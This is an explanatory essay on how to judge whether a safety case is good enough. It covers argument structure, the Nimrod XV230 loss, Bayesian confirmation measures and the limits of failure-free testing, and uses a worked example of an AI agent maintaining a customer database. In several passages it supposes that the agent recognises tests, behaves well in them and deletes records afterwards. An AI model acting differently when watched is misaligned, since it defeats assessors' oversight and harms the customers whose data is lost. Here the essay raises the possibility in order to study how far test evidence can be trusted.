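# Confirmation, defeaters and dialectic in judging whether a safety argument is good enough

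## What a safety argument is and what judging one involves

A safety case is a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, aircraft, railways and medical devices, and since 2024 AI developers have taken up the idea for their most capable models. Someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough to let people use the system, and the methods for deciding come from philosophy of science, argumentation theory and safety engineering.

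British nuclear safety cases date from 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the growth of the practice to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Early safety cases did not always contain much reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement for an explicit argument, explaining how the design and the tests together make the system safe, to the 1970s. Notations for drawing that argument as a tree followed in the 1990s. New defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK now need a safety case to be approved (Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, *Safety Cases*, 2021).

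### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The top claim, at the top of the tree, is the one the whole safety case is meant to establish. Hawkins works through the example of an insulin infusion pump. His top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and he defines each of those words before going further. "Adequately safe", for instance, means that the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.

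The pump's hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins writes one subclaim for each. The move from those three subclaims to the top claim is an argument step. Further steps break each subclaim down until the claims are small enough to rest directly on evidence, meaning observations, measurements or experiments on the system.

The pump's argument step works only if the log is complete. If it omits a fourth hazard, all three subclaims can be true of a pump that kills people. So the step needs a side-claim, which is a further claim that justifies it. Here the side-claim is that the log contains every credible hazard. A side-claim is also called a "warrant", a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument underlies the safety-case notations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, add that a side-claim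 about hazards has to cover them in combination as well as individually. Evidence that the analysts diligently used an accepted method of finding hazards might support it.

Bloomfield and Rushby split the use of evidence into two steps, first from the evidence to a claim about something measured, and then from that claim to one about something useful. For example, developers might start with the measured claim "We reviewed the requirements" and want to conclude "The requirements correctly describe the behaviour we want". To take that second step, they have to explain why a review of that kind would have caught any mistakes.

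A step in an argument is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims and side-claim are true, and inductive if their truth only makes the parent claim likely. Hawkins considers safety arguments mostly inductive, because nobody can prove with certainty that a real system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive by the time the safety case is finished. They argue that if the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and a missing subclaim could hide a safety flaw. They tolerate inductive steps during development, but propose marking each one with a dummy side-claim that reads roughly "something missing here" and has no evidence under it, so that nobody forgets the gap.

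The two positions are closer than they sound. Adding "the log contains every credible hazard" makes the step in the pump argument deductive, but nobody can be certain that this side-claim is true, so the doubt moves from the step to the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and ask only that the premises be plausible enough to survive serious challenge. Stating the side-claim doesn't make the pump any safer, but it seems well worth doing because it gives critics a plain sentence to attack.

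### Who writes safety cases and who assesses them

The developers of a system usually write its safety case, or pay someone to. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes two groups who use it for different purposes. The developers need to satisfy themselves that the system is safe, which means exploring every part of the argument. The assessors, who may work inside or outside the developer's organisation, have to decide whether to allow or recommend the system's use. They try to understand the main reasons for believing the safety case, investigate a few areas that worry them, and sometimes commission their own analyses, but they do not rebuild the case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors finish by writing a "sentencing statement", which records how they understand the system, what they think of the safety case and what they have decided.

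AI developers took up safety cases late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the interest to two papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which both justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024.

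Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, object that the AI field mostly bases its safety cases on tests of the finished model, in which testers looked for dangerous behaviour before release and didn't find enough to worry about. In aerospace, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the test flights are one part of a much longer argument. If AI developers use the name without any of the techniques, the track record of safety cases in other fields gives no reason to trust theirs.

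This is a fair criticism, but it may be hard to act on. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may not be feasible to build a safety case after the fact for a system that uses machine learning, because such systems lack the kind of internal design that could give reasons to believe claims about them. A developer in that position has to rely heavily on tests.

### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

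Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. Hawkins also includes the habit of seeking supporting evidence while ignoring contrary evidence. People who write safety cases are at high risk of this bias because their job is to argue that the system is safe.

The standard example is Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for two years, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

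The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team from the defence ministry, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to figures from the report that appear in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It ended in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft at its home base had any part in the safety case, and that it was signed off during a PowerPoint session. At sign-off, 40% of the risks were still open or badly mitigated, including the one that proved fatal.

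According to the report, this got through because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", a phrase quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. People believed it because the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence. But the aircraft also had a history of fuel leaks over those decades, and people had got used to the leaks and did not change their minds because of them. The aircraft were also getting older, and from the late 1990s the RAF was flying them harder, so the good record came partly from conditions that no longer held. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, concluded that organisations need people who keep asking "What if?" and "Can you prove it?".

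He also criticised the form of military safety cases. He found that they set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined how hazards might make it unsafe, and so they tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". He recommended calling them "Risk Cases" instead, but Feakins and colleagues report that the defence ministry was among the authorities that considered risk cases and rejected them.

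People still disagree about whether the fault lies with safety cases as such. Haddon-Cave calls them invaluable when people use them properly, and his report concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is much more hostile to them. In a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that confirmation bias produces incorrect safety cases and that it affects reviewers as well as writers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

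The Nimrod safety case doesn't settle this question, because it was so poor that we can learn little from it about careful ones. It does lend some support to Leveson's point about reviewers, since an independent adviser was involved throughout and the dangers still went unnoticed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider good outside reviewers a real defence, but one that mostly comes near the end of the process. They want the people writing the safety case to look for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt any part of it, from the first day.

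### An example with forty test runs

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software, to merge duplicate entries and correct addresses in its customer database. The harmful action is deleting customer records without a person's approval.

The claim, C, is that the agent does not delete records without approval in its intended use. The evidence, E, is that testers ran the agent once on each of 40 maintenance tasks, using a copy of the database, and saw no unapproved deletions. In a full safety case, C would be one of several claims supporting the top claim, that the agent is safe enough to maintain the database.

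As it stands, the step from E to C is inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby list what makes a test trustworthy, and their list applies easily here. The method of judging the results has to be sound, so the testers' logs must record every deletion. The test procedure has to be sound, so the 40 tasks must resemble the real work. The testers must also have run the version that the company will use. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a side-claim that nothing else could spoil the test. That side-claim looks doubtful for an AI agent, because an agent that could tell a test from real work might behave well in all 40 runs and delete records afterwards.

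### Prior, posterior, odds and Bayes' rule

Much of the theory about evidence uses probabilities as degrees of belief, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. The prior is how probable an assessor thinks C is before seeing the test results:

P(C)

The posterior is how probable the assessor thinks C is after seeing them. It is the probability that C and E are both true, divided by the probability of E:

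P(C | E) = P(C and E) / P(E)

It is often easier to work with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In symbols:

odds of C = P(C) / P(not C)

Bayes' rule explains how to get from the prior to the posterior. In terms of odds, the assessor multiplies the prior odds by a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

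P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The rule follows from the definition of the posterior, because P(E) cancels when the expression for C is divided by the expression for "not C".

This is useful in practice because the two likelihoods are often easier to estimate than the posterior. It is hard to judge directly how probable it is that the agent is safe given 40 clean runs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking instead how probable those runs would be if the agent were safe, because people naturally think of the facts about a system as causing what they observe.

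For the agent, the likelihood under "not C" is still hard to estimate, because "not C" covers agents with very different failure rates. Forty runs would almost certainly expose an agent that deletes records on every second task, and almost certainly miss one that does so once in ten thousand tasks. The prior is also a problem because it depends on the assessor. Two assessors who agree on both likelihoods can still reach very different conclusions if their priors were far apart.

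Anyone judging the agent's safety case therefore has to work out how strongly the 40 clean runs support C, and whether that support is enough. They also have to work out which objections still hold after replies. A critic may say the test tasks were too easy, the developer may answer with harder ones, and the critic may have a reply to that. If two assessors have considered all of this and still disagree about whether to release the agent, they need a way to settle it.

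## Measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim with Bayes' rule

An assessor can start by using Bayes' rule to measure how strongly the 40 clean runs support C. Suppose the assessor has no prior opinion about the agent and sets P(C) at 0.5. If C is true, the runs should be clean unless the logs record a deletion that never happened, so the assessor sets P(E | C) at 0.95. To estimate P(E | not C), the assessor imagines an unsafe agent that deletes records in 4% of runs. The probability that this agent completes all 40 runs without a deletion is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 0.2.

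The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 4.75 gives posterior odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.83.

### Why a high posterior can mislead

In a different case, the agent already has a good reputation, so the assessor's prior is 0.75, and the testers choose easy tasks that rarely give the agent a reason to delete anything. Even an unsafe agent would get through these cleanly 60% of the time, so P(E | not C) is 0.6 and the likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 1 by this ratio again gives posterior odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.83.

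The easy tasks contributed much less to that figure, raising the assessor's confidence from 0.75 to 0.83, while the realistic tasks raised it from 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that confidence in a claim is different from confidence that the evidence justifies it. The people who believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would also have reported a high posterior, whether or not the safety case had raised it.

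In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vincenzo Crupi uses Rudolf Carnap's word "firmness" for how probable a claim is after the evidence, and "relevance" for how much the evidence changed that probability. A positive test for a very rare disease can make the disease far more probable than it was but still leave it improbable. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) object to ranking claims by their posterior probabilities because the evidence may have lowered the probability of the top-ranked claim.

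The choice also affects how people treat unfavourable evidence. Crupi discusses a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as support for the father's guilt, and who would have taken a denial as support for it too. The psychiatrist could be right both times if support means a high posterior, but not if it means an increase in probability, because whenever E raises the probability of C, the absence of E lowers it. In that second sense, developers who count clean runs in their agent's favour must count an unapproved deletion against it. With the realistic tasks, a log showing at least one such deletion would lower the assessor's probability for the claim from 0.5 to 0.06.

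### Six confirmation measures

A confirmation measure gives the support a score of its own. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed one in 1921 that takes the ratio of posterior to prior:

Keynes: log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

The logarithm, here to base 10, makes irrelevant evidence score zero and evidence against the claim score below zero. In 1982 Ellery Eells used the difference instead:

Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)

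Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked with the likelihood ratio while breaking codes in the Second World War. Good's measure is its logarithm:

Good: log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim compared the same two likelihoods in 1952, on a scale from −1 to 1:

Kemeny and Oppenheim: [ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

To use Good's measure or Kemeny and Oppenheim's, an assessor has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test passed. Developers claim that their oracle is sound because they checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old check did not test the oracle against the new ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby put the Kemeny and Oppenheim score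 at zero. Zero seems a little harsh when only a few requirements have changed, since a generally bad oracle would probably have failed the old check. But the assessor clearly needed to ask whether the requirements had changed, and asking "how confident are you in the oracle?" would not have raised that issue.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that meet three conditions: the score depends only on the prior and the posterior, it rises with the posterior, and it falls as the prior rises. All four measures above meet these conditions, because Bayes' rule lets one rewrite the likelihoods. A measure that Carnap published in 1962 does not:

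Carnap: P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)

This score also depends on how probable the evidence was. Atkinson (2009), in *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji’s measure*, explains why that is a defect. Someone could add an irrelevant fact to the evidence, such as a coin landing heads. The posterior for C stays at 0.83, but the combined evidence is half as probable as the clean runs alone, and Carnap's score drops from 0.19 to 0.09. (Atkinson also credits Carnap with the difference measure that Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Eells.)

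Shogenji (2012), in *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed a measure that meets a fourth condition as well:

Shogenji: 1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C)

The fourth condition applies to two claims that are independent of each other both before and after the evidence is considered. If each claim scores above some threshold, the claim that both are true must also score above it. Atkinson proved that all measures meeting the four conditions rank cases in the same order as Shogenji's measure.

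This property seems to suit safety cases, which combine many claims, but it also means that a combined claim can score well and still be improbable. Take ten independent claims, each with a prior of 0.5 and a posterior of 0.83. Each scores 0.72 on Shogenji's measure, and so does the claim that all ten are true. The probability that all ten are true is only about 0.15. The evidence has raised it from 0.001, but it is still far too low to justify releasing a system. An assessor needs to know both how much the evidence helped and how probable the claim is now.

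### When the measures disagree

The table scores the realistic and easy tasks and adds a set of strict tests. Passing the strict tests raises C from 0.9 to 0.99. An unsafe agent would pass them only about 9% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 11.

| Measure | Realistic tasks (0.5 to 0.83) | Easy tasks (0.75 to 0.83) | Strict tests (0.9 to 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
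| Eells | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Carnap | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Shogenji | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The realistic tasks score higher than the easy ones on all six measures. The strict tests score highest on Good's measure but no better than the easy tasks on Keynes's, because a probability of 0.9 has little room to rise, while the odds can rise without limit.

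The measures can also give conflicting results for improbable claims. Atkinson compares a rise in probability from 1/32 to 1/8 with a rise from 1/4 to 1/2. The first counts as stronger support on Keynes's measure, because the probability quadruples rather than doubles, but the second counts as stronger on the difference measure, because the probability increases by 0.25 rather than about 0.09.

Measures of confirmation can disagree about strong evidence when the claim was already probable. With a prior of 0.9, the Keynes score can never exceed 0.05, however good the evidence is, so an assessor who set one Keynes threshold for a whole safety case would reject excellent tests of claims that were already probable. Bloomfield and Rushby are not much troubled by disagreement between the measures, because safety assessors want strong evidence and the measures are likely to agree when the evidence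 is strong. That may be true of claims that start out doubtful.

Keynes's measure has another weakness, which philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Suppose the developers add an unrelated claim to C, such as that the company will pass its next tax audit, which has a probability of 0.5. The clean runs have nothing to do with tax, so the combined claim gets the same Keynes score as C alone, 0.22. Its Eells score is half that of C, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 2.11. Developers could therefore claim more than their tests could show without lowering their Keynes score.

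Crupi reports something close to a consensus against Keynes's ratio as a measure of support, but no agreement on a replacement. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed a further candidate. When the evidence is favourable, it is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

[ P(C | E) − P(C) ] / [ 1 − P(C) ]

On this measure, the realistic tasks remove 65% of the doubt, the easy tasks 30% and the strict tests 90%. Other philosophers defend the difference or the likelihood ratio. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* describes Zalabardo's argument that the likelihood ratio is adequate and that the difference and the plain ratio are not. Alan Hájek and James Joyce, whom Crupi cites, suspect that the measures capture different kinds of support and that no single measure has to be the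 correct one.

The likelihood ratio looks like the best default for safety cases. An assessor can calculate it without first settling on a prior for C. Crupi explains that, unlike with the other relevance measures, the support it measures from one piece of evidence is the same whether or not the assessor has seen a second piece, provided the two are independent given C and given not C. The assessor can then score the pieces separately and add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios.

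Bloomfield and Rushby still like Keynes's measure because it lets an assessor check probability estimates against each other. Bayes' rule implies that P(C | E) / P(C) equals P(E | C) / P(E), so estimates of all four probabilities should give the same ratio on both sides. Someone who says that the clean runs raised the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.95, but who also puts P(E | C) at 0.95 and P(E) at 0.575, has made a mistake, because the two ratios are 1.9 and 1.65. Bloomfield and Rushby would then use a measure such as Good's to see how well the evidence separates the claim from its negation.

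### Choosing a second piece of evidence

Once the realistic tasks have raised C to 0.83, the developers may want to raise it further. Call the clean runs E1 and the next piece of evidence E2. There are two ways to write the probability that C, E1 and E2 are all true:

P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × P(C | E1 and E2)

P(E1) × P(C | E1) × P(E2 | C and E1)

These must be equal. Cancelling P(E1) and rearranging gives

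P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises the probability of C. The right side is large when E2 is likely if C is true but unlikely given E1 alone. Bloomfield and Rushby, who give this derivation, conclude that developers who already have successful tests should look for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the software done without running it.

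Forty more clean runs of the same kind would be unsurprising. An unsafe agent that passed the first 40 probably fails rarely or behaves well in tests, so it would probably pass the next 40 too. If the assessor puts the chance of such an agent passing again at 0.8, then P(E2 | E1) is 0.92 and C rises only from 0.83 to 0.85.

Suppose instead that engineers inspect the access controls on the database and report that they block every unapproved deletion. The assessor gives this report a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false, regardless of the test results. P(E2 | E1) is now 0.76, and the probability of C rises to 0.98.

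The second 40 runs should get the same weight as the first only if the agent could be unsafe in just one way, by deleting records in exactly 4% of runs, independently each time. In that case, they would multiply the odds by 4.75 again and take C to 0.96.

### What a test measured and what people infer from it

All these calculations assume that E bears on C in the way the assessor thinks. Bloomfield and Rushby separate measured claims from useful ones partly to test that assumption, and they illustrate this with a story from the Second World War.

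The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It had counted the bullet holes in planes returning from combat and found 1.11 per square foot on the engines, 1.55 on the fuel system, 1.73 on the fuselage and 1.8 on the rest of the plane. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the parts with the fewest holes, such as the engines, rather than the fuselage. The counts came only from planes that had survived, so they showed how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down. Planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back.

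The measured claim was about damage and the useful claim was about survival, and writing them down separately makes the difference clear. The two claims could also differ for the agent, where the measured claim is that the logs of 40 runs show no unapproved deletions. If the testers had discarded every run in which the agent crashed, and records went missing during those crashes, the measured claim would be true but C would be false.

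Evidence can also support a claim without supporting something that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card and says truthfully that it is an ace. This raises the probability that the card is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence for every part of a combined claim, and they apply confirmation measures to the useful claim, because the rest of the safety case relies on it.

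An observation that fits a claim can still count against it. On Jean Nicod's account of evidence, a black raven should support the claim that all ravens are black. Good invented a case in which it does the opposite. In his example, we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so the likelihood ratio that a black raven gives for "all ravens are black" is about 0.1. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, seeing a black raven lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to about 0.09.

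Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that assessors should always consider what else could explain the evidence. A suspiciously perfect record in tests of AI agents might be a similar case. If safe agents usually make a few harmless mistakes in 40 tasks, and agents that recognise a test make none, then a log with no mistakes could lower the probability of C.

### Priors and the many ways to be unsafe

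The oldest objection to Bayesian methods is that nobody can say where the priors should come from. Crupi distinguishes permissive Bayesians, who accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability, from impermissive ones, who think further principles narrow the choice, perhaps to a single value. Carnap hoped to derive priors from logic, but many philosophers now think the difficulties can't be overcome.

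The usual reply is to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. Multiplying the odds by a ratio of 4.75 raises a sceptic's probability from 0.1 to 0.35 and an enthusiast's from 0.9 to 0.98. They still disagree about the agent, but they agree on how much the tests contributed.

This answer is incomplete because "not C" describes many kinds of agent, and P(E | not C) is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks each kind is. The figure of 0.2 was based on a single harm rate of 4%. Suppose the assessor thinks an unsafe agent is equally likely to have a harm rate of 4% or 0.1%. An agent with the lower rate would get through all 40 runs without a harmful deletion about 96% of the time. With the same 5% chance that the logs record a deletion that never happened, its logs would be clean about 91% of the time. P(E | not C) is then about 0.55,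 and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 1.7. The ratio therefore still depends on a prior, in this case the assessor's prior over the different ways an agent could be unsafe.

*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) gives the condition under which one piece of evidence supports a claim over its rival at least as strongly as another does, whatever the priors. The first must do so for every pair of specific hypotheses, one from each side. If the logs are reliable, 80 clean runs meet this condition when compared with 40, because an agent with any harm rate above zero is less likely to complete 80 runs without harm than 40. Assessors with quite different priors can therefore agree that the longer test was better while disagreeing about how strongly it supports the claim.

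An agent that recognises tests is harder to assess, because more runs do not expose it. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a one in five chance that an unsafe agent would behave well in every test. Then P(E | not C) can't fall below 0.19, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5 even after a million clean runs. Scientists have a similar problem with broad theories. Crupi explains that researchers can often calculate how frequently a result would occur in a controlled experiment if the hypothesis were false, but it is much less clear how to do that when the alternatives are too vague and various to list.

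This seems the most damaging objection for AI systems, because much of the evidence about them comes from tests and nobody has a full list of the ways they could fail. The assessor can still use the calculation to find which assumption limits the result, and so what the next piece of evidence should address.

### Evidence already known, and tests that shaped the system

If an assessor is already certain of E, then P(E) is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, so E appears to support nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The usual example is Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein's theory of relativity explained it. Most people still consider the orbit good evidence for the theory. An assessor who hears about the 40 clean runs before setting a prior has the same problem.

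Crupi describes two responses to this problem. Some Bayesians imagine what they would have believed if they had not known E. Others say that the likelihoods can be objective and do not change when the evidence comes in. The second response works fairly well for tests, because an engineer who knows that this agent passed can still calculate how often an agent with a 4% harm rate would pass.

Evidence may support a safety claim only weakly if the developers used that evidence to build the system. Some philosophers of science hold that a fact cannot support a theory if someone shaped the theory to fit it, because the theory was then never at risk of getting that fact wrong. Others disagree, but Bayes' rule gives much the same answer here without that assumption. If the developers kept retraining the agent on the same 40 tasks until it passed them all, it was bound to produce clean runs whether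 or not it is safe elsewhere. P(E | not C) is then nearly as high as P(E | C), so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the tests provide almost no support for C. The final logs would look the same if the agent had passed without being trained on those tasks, so an assessor has to ask about the history of the tests as well as their results.

### Whether people can supply the numbers

Psychologists have good evidence that people handle probabilities badly. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In another, people were told about a disease that affects 1% of the population and a test that never misses it but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. When asked how probable the disease is after a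 positive result, they gave answers that averaged 85%, but the correct figure is about 9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend human judgement by suggesting that people are answering a question about support. Linda's description gives no support to "bank teller" and strong support to "feminist", so it supports the combined claim better than "bank teller" alone. A positive test result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, and people express that by choosing a large number. On this view, confirmation measures are close to how people naturally weigh evidence.

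*The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy* offers a similar explanation of the Linda result, and *Shogenji’s measure of justification and the inverse conjunction fallacy* (2013) challenges it. People make a closely related mistake even without being given any evidence, and a measure of evidential support can hardly explain that. Even if Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the psychology, it is only partly reassuring, because someone deciding whether to release the agent also needs the posterior. An assessor who answers 85% when the truth is 9% will make a terrible decision, however well they judged the support. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that assessors should say whether they are judging the support or the posterior, and should apply Bayes' rule in cases like the disease test.

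Bloomfield and Rushby respond to doubts about the numbers mainly by arguing that assessors don't need precise ones. They describe three levels of rigour. Experts can estimate each probability and calculate the scores, choose from a list of phrases that stand for numbers, or reason informally about whether the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. The phrases run from "certain" (1.0) through "very confident" (0.99), "confident" (0.9), "neutral" (0.5) and "surprised" (0.1) to "very surprised" (0.01).

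Most of the objections don't apply to the informal version. People can see without a number that a test oracle checked against last year's requirements may be unsound, or that easy tasks prove little. The list of phrases is less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby call an expert's move from neutral to confident "rather lukewarm" because it scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, but a move from neutral to complete certainty would score only 0.30, and the move they describe means a likelihood ratio of 9. The neighbouring phrases are also far apart, since "confident" means odds of 9 to 1 and "very confident" means 99 to 1.

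Bloomfield and Rushby advise against rigidly requiring any particular score. They recommend using numbers for "what if" experiments, in which assessors change one estimate and see how much the conclusion changes. If the assessor of the database agent keeps the prior at 0.5 and raises P(E | not C) from 0.2 to 0.6, the posterior drops from 0.83 to 0.61, so it makes sense to check the difficulty of the test tasks before refining the numbers.

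## From failure-free tests to a claim about the whole system

The likelihood ratio of 4.75 for the 40 clean runs came from a guess that an unsafe agent deletes records in 4% of runs. An assessor can avoid that guess by treating the harm rate as unknown. The harm rate here is the probability that the agent deletes records without approval on a task picked at random from its real work. A uniform prior treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the tests. If the logs are reliable, Bayes' rule then gives, after n clean runs,

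P(harm rate < x) = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

With 40 clean runs, this probability reaches 95% when x is about 7%, so the assessor can be 95% sure that the agent deletes records on fewer than 7 tasks in 100. Many companies would find that bound too high. The testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower it to 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is three divided by the bound.

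The same prior also predicts what will happen in use. The probability that the next m tasks all go cleanly is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 40 clean runs, the probability of another 40 is 41/81, or just over half. If the company gives the agent 1,000 tasks in its first year, the probability of no unapproved deletions is about 4%.

### Testing for very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Their usual target for catastrophic failures is a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

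They also worked out how much testing could support such a figure. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for some period without failing should give it a 50% chance of lasting that long again. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, that observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability can make up for less testing, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

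In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy of the system until it failed once would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug is harder to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

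In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They denied setting a fixed limit, although some readers had taken the earlier results to mean that testing can never support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or so. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but they thought this raised other doubts, such as whether the test oracle is trustworthy. Similarly, AI developers may well be able to pay for 30,000 runs of a database agent, but if the logs omit some kinds of deletion altogether, 30,000 clean runs are no better evidence about those deletions than 40.

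### Confidence that the system has no critical fault

The uniform prior gives no probability to a harm rate of exactly zero, so with this prior no number of clean runs can make C probable. Yet some software really has no critical faults, meaning defects that could lead to a critical failure, and engineers can have reasons to believe this that don't come from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby bring those reasons in as confidence, which here is the probability that the system has no critical fault. A system without one cannot fail critically, so the probability of failure on a single demand is

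P(failure) = P(fails if faulty) × (1 − confidence)

A demand is one occasion when the system has to work, such as a flight or a maintenance task. For the agent, the engineers' report on the access controls has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.9 without any test results. If a faulty agent deletes records on 4% of tasks, the probability of failure is 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.004 per task.

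Regulators have tended to rely on only one of the two factors. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect set confidence at zero and asked for enough random testing to show a failure probability below 10⁻³. Had they accepted a confidence of 0.9 from other evidence, tests showing 10⁻² would have been enough. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that a faulty system will fail, which would require a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Bloomfield and Rushby call that completely implausible, and turn instead to the requirement behind the number, which is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. For this they need the probability of surviving n demands:

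P(survival) = confidence + (1 − confidence) × (1 − P(fails if faulty))ⁿ

For the agent, this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.96⁴⁰, or 0.92, over 40 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks it gives 0.90, because a faulty agent would almost certainly have failed by then. The probability never drops below 0.9, however long the company uses the agent. The uniform prior gave 0.04 for the same 1,000 tasks, even though that figure took 40 clean runs into account. An assessor who uses the higher figure is relying almost entirely on the access-control report.

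A confidence of 0.9 is also less reassuring when it applies to many systems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a regulator who approves ten aircraft types at that level should expect one to be faulty. A developer that releases several AI models a year would reach ten models fairly soon.

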